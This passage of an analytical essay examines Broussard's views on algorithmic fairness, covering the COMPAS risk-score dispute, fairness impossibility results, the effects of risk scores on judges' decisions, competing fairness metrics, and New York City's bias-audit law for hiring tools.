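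Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, which needs no cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: if a set of people receives a score of 0.7, then 70 percent of them reoffend, in each group separately.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
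- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. If x is not 1, this rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If x is 1, y must be 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

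Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result applies equally to human decision-makers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use COMPAS to show what computers can't do, because a panel of wise judges who estimated each defendant's risk by discussion would face the same conflict.

### Does the conflict call for a social choice?

One reading of the mathematics fits Broussard's distinction between mathematical and social fairness. *Bias in the Machine?* argues that the dispute is about which conception of fairness should govern decisions about liberty, and that no technical adjustment can settle it. Chouldechova had already written in 2017 that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

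On a less sympathetic reading, there was never much of a dilemma, because unequal error rates are a poor sign of unfairness. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who wrote that "Disparate false positive rates are not a measure of racial bias" under the definition she used.

An invented example shows why someone might think so. Suppose every defendant has either a 60 percent or a 20 percent chance of reoffending, and the tool identifies which, labelling the first kind high risk. One group of 1,000 has 750 people at 60 percent and 250 at 20 percent. Another has 500 of each. In the first group, 300 of the 500 people who don't reoffend are labelled high risk, a false positive rate of 60 percent. In the second, 200 of 600 are, a rate of 33 percent. The tool treats people with the same risk identically in both groups, so the gap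 comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of high-risk and low-risk people.

Trying to remove disparities can also do harm. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the Broward data to estimate the effects of requiring courts to detain the same proportion of Black and white defendants. About 17 percent of those detained would be low risk, and violent crime would rise by an estimated 9 percent. Equal detention rates are a different requirement from equal error rates, and Chouldechova considered that requirement hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

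The sceptics are right that a false positive gap can't by itself establish that a tool treats similar people differently, but the label still has consequences for the people who receive it. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label brings a fixed extra penalty, the difference between two groups in the average penalty for non-reoffenders equals that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a label that added 100 days in jail would add about 21 more days, on average, for Black defendants who did not reoffend than for white defendants who did not reoffend. If the label instead brought a place in a useful treatment programme, the same gap would mean that a larger share of these Black defendants got help.

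The case for a social choice can hold even if some fairness metrics are better than others. Predictive parity may well be the better test of the score, while the false positive rate is more useful for seeing whom its use harms. No formula can determine how much jail time a 60 percent risk justifies. That is close to Broussard's point, although the same question would arise if a judge estimated the risk without a computer.

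### Arrests are not crimes

All these measures are weakened by counting arrests rather than crimes, which researchers can't observe. Chouldechova notes that, in the FBI figures available to her, American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some of the people the table lists as not reoffending therefore probably did reoffend. These errors may also differ by race. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points to racial bias in where police go and how severely they act.

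If half of each group reoffends, but police catch 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in the other, the records will show base rates of 40 and 30 percent. A tool calibrated to those records will give the first group higher scores on average, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, and an auditor who checks it against the same records will find nothing wrong. This is the biased-data problem from mortgage lending, except that police help to create the data. Broussard's demand to fix the human system is persuasive here because more even policing would improve the evidence, and neither Northpointe's test nor ProPublica's can detect the problem from arrest records alone.

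### What judges did with the scores

A risk score affects a defendant only when people act on it. In Wisconsin, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. On appeal, Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan testified that he hadn't designed the software for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS. Zilly complained to Angwin and colleagues that the score ignored his religious conversion and his efforts to stop using drugs, which he could at least have explained to a person.

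In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, published by the UCLA Law Review, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compiled more than 10,000 Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. They built a causal diagram of how judges decide whether to include confinement in a sentence, and used it to compare similar defendants in the two periods. People with low scores were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before COMPAS, and people with high scores were much more likely to be. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened.

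Those results are compatible. If, hypothetically, confinement fell from 40 to 35 percent in one group and from 30 to 20 percent in the other, both groups would be better off even though the gap between them grew from 10 points to 15. Both children in the cookie example also gained from unequal shares, but they agreed to their trade, whereas no defendant in Broward agreed to this one. A group's average gain also doesn't help a person whose high score led to confinement.

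It is also unclear how risk scores would have affected sentences in the study. In 2016 David Scharf, an official at the Broward sheriff's office, told ProPublica that the county used the scores only in hearings on pretrial release, not in sentencing. The judge who ran most of those hearings said he hadn't relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. Scores might still affect sentences indirectly, for instance if people who await trial at home strike different plea deals from people in jail. Other changes in Broward may also account for some of the shift, and a comparison of two periods can't easily rule that out.

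Randomised trials are better at this, and so far they give little support to either enthusiasts or critics. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the first such trial, of a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, produced a null result. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. The review also describes research in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. A computational check could detect this pattern.

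### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

Courts continued to use risk scores after the dispute. *Algorithmic discrimination* recounts that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, subject to conditions concerning its limitations. *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper on regulation, says judges and parole boards have increasingly relied on such scores over the past decade. The evidence on bias has grown more slowly than the use of the tools. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) observed that the debate drew largely on one study of one tool in one county, and researchers were still reanalysing the Broward data in 2026.

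Newer systems use more than a questionnaire at booking. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reported that Michigan's prison department had scheduled a pilot for December 1, 2026, at selected men's prisons. The department brought in the nonprofit Recidiviz to help build a classification system that uses continually updated data. The resulting security level affects how freely prisoners can move and whether they can take vocational training or college courses. Officials expect predictions of future violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated the figure.

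Even a large improvement may leave most such predictions wrong, because serious violence is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that a COMPAS label for violent reoffending was right 47 percent of the time in Broward, where the base rate in the data was 17.3 percent. At a base rate of 3 percent, which is more typical of violent rearrest before trial, a tool that distinguished reoffenders from others equally well would be right only 12 percent of the time. Courts would then have to detain between eight and nine people to prevent one violent offence.

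## Choosing a fairness metric: her advice to auditors and the research on fair machine learning

Broussard's main remedy for unfair software is the algorithmic audit. She calls auditing "the best tool we have right now" and wants it used on systems as different as criminal justice software, credit scoring and online reviews. She has a professional stake in auditing because she has consulted for ORCAA, an auditing firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

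### What an auditor does

Broussard's essay on auditing opens with Sujin Kim, a University of Michigan student who was applying to 15 graduate programmes and took the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, remotely in 2021. Software compared Kim's face with her identity photo, and the testing company then withheld her scores over what an agent called a problem with her pictures. Kim guessed that her face had been out of the frame, but Broussard suspected racial bias, because a government study had found facial recognition 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one.

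An audit could show whether the software fails some groups more than others, though it can't establish what happened to Kim. ORCAA's auditors start by asking what it means for the algorithm to work, and how it could fail and for whom. For exam software, working might mean catching impostors without holding up honest students. The auditors consult people the system affects and list the subgroups it might fail, including combinations of race, gender and disability. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 9 percent of Black women but 1 percent each of Black men, white women and white men, in groups of equal size. Separate tests by race and gender would show error rates of 5 percent for Black students and 5 percent for women, but wouldn't reveal the 9 percent rate for Black women.

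The auditors then choose the fairness metric that best suits the context and run the test. They can do this by hand or use software such as AI Fairness 360, Aequitas or Pilot, which Broussard helped ORCAA build. They also need to repeat the test, because a model gets worse as the world changes. Finally, the organisation has to be ready to say "no" to the system, which Broussard admits few people are willing to do after spending thousands or millions of dollars on it.

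### Twenty-one definitions

Broussard writes that there are about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and that they are "mutually exclusive". She gives no source for the number, but it probably comes from *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018), a tutorial by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The total varies by source, and *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) lists 20.

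A system can satisfy more than one definition of fairness. Equalized odds, for example, requires two groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Equal opportunity requires only the same false negative rate, so every system that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity.

Verma and Rubin tested one program against most of the fairness definitions on their list. They trained it on 1,000 German loan applications to predict who had good credit, then compared its results for married and divorced men with its results for married and divorced women. A "positive" here is a prediction of good credit, so a false positive helps the applicant.

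| Definition | What should match | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group fairness | Share predicted to have good credit | 81% | 75% | Fails |
| Predictive parity | Share of good predictions that were right | 73% | 74% | Passes |
| Equal opportunity | Share of people with good credit predicted to have it | 86% | 86% | Passes |
| False positive balance | Share of people with bad credit predicted to have good credit | 70% | 55% | Fails |
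| Overall accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 68% | 71% | Passes |

The program satisfied five definitions of fairness and failed eight. It failed equalized odds because only one of the two error rates matched. Verma and Rubin also had to decide how much difference to tolerate. They treated a gap of 3 percentage points in accuracy as minor, but not a gap of 6 points in predictions of good credit.

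The conflict behind Broussard's statement is real, but as the COMPAS dispute showed, it arises only when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) worked out which of seven common measures can hold together under those conditions. They found that any two can, but never more than three. Of the 12 combinations to which no further measure can be added, seven have two measures and five have three.

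Those results concern exact equality, and they need not hold when small differences between groups are allowed. In the invented example from the COMPAS dispute, the base rates were 50 and 40 percent. The label was correct for 60 percent of the people who received it and caught 60 percent of reoffenders in each group, which gave false positive rates of 40 and 27 percent. If the label is instead correct for 62.5 percent of those who receive it in the first group and 57.5 percent in the second, and catches 57.5 and 62.5 percent of reoffenders, the false positive rates become 34.5 and 30.8 percent. The groups then differ by 5 points or less on all three measures.

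Researchers have found similar room for compromise in real data. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that, in experiments on 18 datasets, allowing small disparities left plenty of models approximately fair by several conflicting measures. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) built a method that improves three standard fairness measures together with little loss of performance. But a compromise may require different cutoffs for different groups, and *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* notes legal pressure against relying directly on demographic attributes.

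Broussard is still right that somebody has to choose, since no formula determines whether a 5-point gap is acceptable. But instead of choosing a single metric, as she advises, auditors can report several and explain which gaps they would tolerate.

### The same metric for similar algorithms

Broussard concludes from the supposed conflict that policymakers would need to evaluate all similar algorithms by the same fairness metric. Fixing the metric in advance would prevent a vendor from running every test and advertising the one it passed.

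The difficulty is deciding which algorithms are similar, because nearly identical code could be harmless in one use and unfair in another. In *Just Machines*, Castro imagines a tool that predicts violent offences and wrongly flags more men than women. If the people it flags are offered free anger management counselling, the unequal false positive rates seem harmless, since men who don't need the counselling can decline it. If a court uses such a tool to deny bail, wrong flags put people in jail. Yet equalising the rates by flagging women at a lower level of risk would also be unfair, because some women would lose their freedom just to balance the figures.

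Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn more generally against carrying a definition of fairness from one setting to another. In hiring, a false negative at the first screening ends an applicant's chances, while a false positive leads to an unnecessary interview. In a criminal court, false positives may matter more. Selbst and colleagues add that concerns can differ even between two courts. Broussard accepts that one test won't suit every industry, but even a single industry is too broad a category for one test. Her proposal works better if "similar" algorithms are those with similar consequences for the people they are used to judge.

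### Evidence or verdict

Broussard told MIT Technology Review that computers are poor at solving social issues, but in the same interview she praised the new "mathematical methods for evaluating fairness" and said she was very optimistic about auditing. Even if mathematics misses social fairness, these views are compatible if people treat a metric as evidence to weigh. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) takes this view of metrics, describing an audit's outputs as "evidence for a person, not a verdict".

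Most of Broussard's essay supports this reading. Her auditors consider qualitative as well as quantitative factors, consult the people affected and may recommend dropping the system. But she also writes that to consider an algorithm fair, someone must choose which kind of fairness is "the standard", which makes the metric a pass-or-fail test. She doesn't explain what auditors should do if a system passes and the people it affects still object. Her idea of social fairness suggests that the objection should outweigh the passing result, but her procedure doesn't include that rule.

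The numbers can be very valuable as evidence. O'Neil said on SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (2026) that it is hard to prove that a biased hiring system harmed one particular woman, since the employer may have had a valid reason to reject her. With enough data, it is much easier to prove that the system disadvantages women as a group. Before founding ORCAA, she analysed a payday lender's records for the Illinois attorney general. The state limited interest to about 36 percent a year, but compulsory insurance pushed the effective rate above 500 percent. She said her graph persuaded the judge that the lender should pay customers back.

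Measurement can also help people who disagree about what counts as unfair. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of a textbook that Narayanan co-wrote, discusses a study of Uber drivers in which women earned 7 percent less per hour than men. Differences in experience, location and driving speed explained the gap, and the study found no discrimination by customers or the algorithm. The chapter argues that this idea of discrimination is too narrow, because harassment might drive women off the platform before they gain experience. But it points out that Uber could make harassment easier to report before people agree on what counts as discrimination.

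### Faults outside the formula

Before Broussard's book appeared, several researchers had explained what fairness metrics leave out. Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts and workplaces, rather than of the tools inside them. A vendor's guarantee that its risk tool keeps racial disparities below a certain level can fail if judges follow only some of the tool's recommendations. Selbst and colleagues also pointed out that firing someone can be legal or illegal depending on the reason, although the outcome is the same. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) described a gap between "our human understanding of fairness and mathematical formulas for fairness", and likewise stressed how people reach a decision.

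This is more precise than Broussard's contrast between equal shares and shares that people accept, and it leads to different advice. Selbst and colleagues want designers to treat the judges and institutions around a tool as part of the system, while Broussard more often asks whether to use the tool at all.

Castro argues that the problem lies in the rule a system applies. Most metrics test only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of a rule. A tool might impartially label everyone likely to be rearrested as high risk, but if police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, that rule is unfair even when applied impartially. Castro therefore treats metrics as useful warning signs, but holds that satisfying them is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

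Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) comes closest to Broussard's demand to fix the human system and offers a clearer plan for doing so. He contrasts formal fairness, which concerns only the moment of decision, with substantive fairness, which also takes in the surrounding inequality. He argues that reformers should reduce both the disparities that exist before a decision and the harm that an unfavourable decision causes. Equal base rates would remove the mathematical conflict, while a smaller penalty would leave it in place but make it matter less. By ProPublica's figures, if a high-risk label added 10 days in jail instead of 100, the average racial difference in added jail time among people who did not reoffend would fall from about 21 days to 2.

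Green's argument also counts against Broussard's advice to auditors. He thinks choosing one definition of fairness at the expense of the others leads to narrow reforms that leave unjust institutions in place. For example, an auditor who picks the best metric for a bail algorithm has already accepted that a prediction should decide who goes to jail.

Narayanan has moved furthest from the metrics. In 2018 he welcomed the variety of fairness definitions. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he says fairness is too narrow a frame and calls bias audits a ritual. He says that makers of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but that to his knowledge none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product can predict job performance. One video interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when investigators digitally added a bookshelf to the background.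 A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but it would pass a comparison of selection rates because every group would have the same chance.

Broussard's procedure partly meets this criticism, because her auditors first ask what it means for the algorithm to work. Narayanan attacks audits that skip this question and go straight to the metric. His other objections are harder for Broussard to answer. He argues that many people harmed by algorithms mainly need an explanation and a way to appeal, and Kim's case fits this argument. The testing company released her scores after a researcher she worked with complained on Twitter, and even an excellent audit of the software would have come too late to help her. Narayanan also thinks the public should decide through democratic politics how much inequality to correct, whereas Broussard leaves the choice of metric largely to auditors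 and policymakers.

### What audit laws have achieved

New York City has tried something close to Broussard's proposal of one metric for similar algorithms. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law of its kind in the world. The auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, but the city sets no minimum.

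For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 of these audits, and concluded that they were inadequate as tests for bias. Many lacked demographic data, and the ratios of tools that seemed acceptable could often fall below 0.8, depending on the demographics of the applicants whose data was missing. The prescribed metric also poorly matched how employers use the tools. For software that scores applicants, the law compares how many in each group score above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 people, of whom 16 are men. The official ratio for women is a perfect 1.0, while the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

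Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 published audit reports. The researchers suspected that companies were posting good results and withholding bad ones, since lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. Employers also have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

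Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. State auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

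New York requires only a small part of the thorough audit Broussard recommends, so these failures don't show that such an audit would fail. But they suggest that companies won't pay for thorough audits unless they have to. O'Neil told SuperDataScience that she founded ORCAA expecting employers to worry about discrimination law, but that they mostly didn't. She said her private clients disappeared after Donald Trump's re-election, though she was encouraged that Illinois and Connecticut had passed auditing laws that take effect in 2027.

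Auditors also need to know which systems exist. Broussard describes an earlier New York task force on the city's own algorithms, which disbanded after a year because it lacked resources and the city wouldn't give it the data. The city now publishes an annual list of its algorithmic tools, and the 2026 list was the longest yet. But a state audit that year criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI systems, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).
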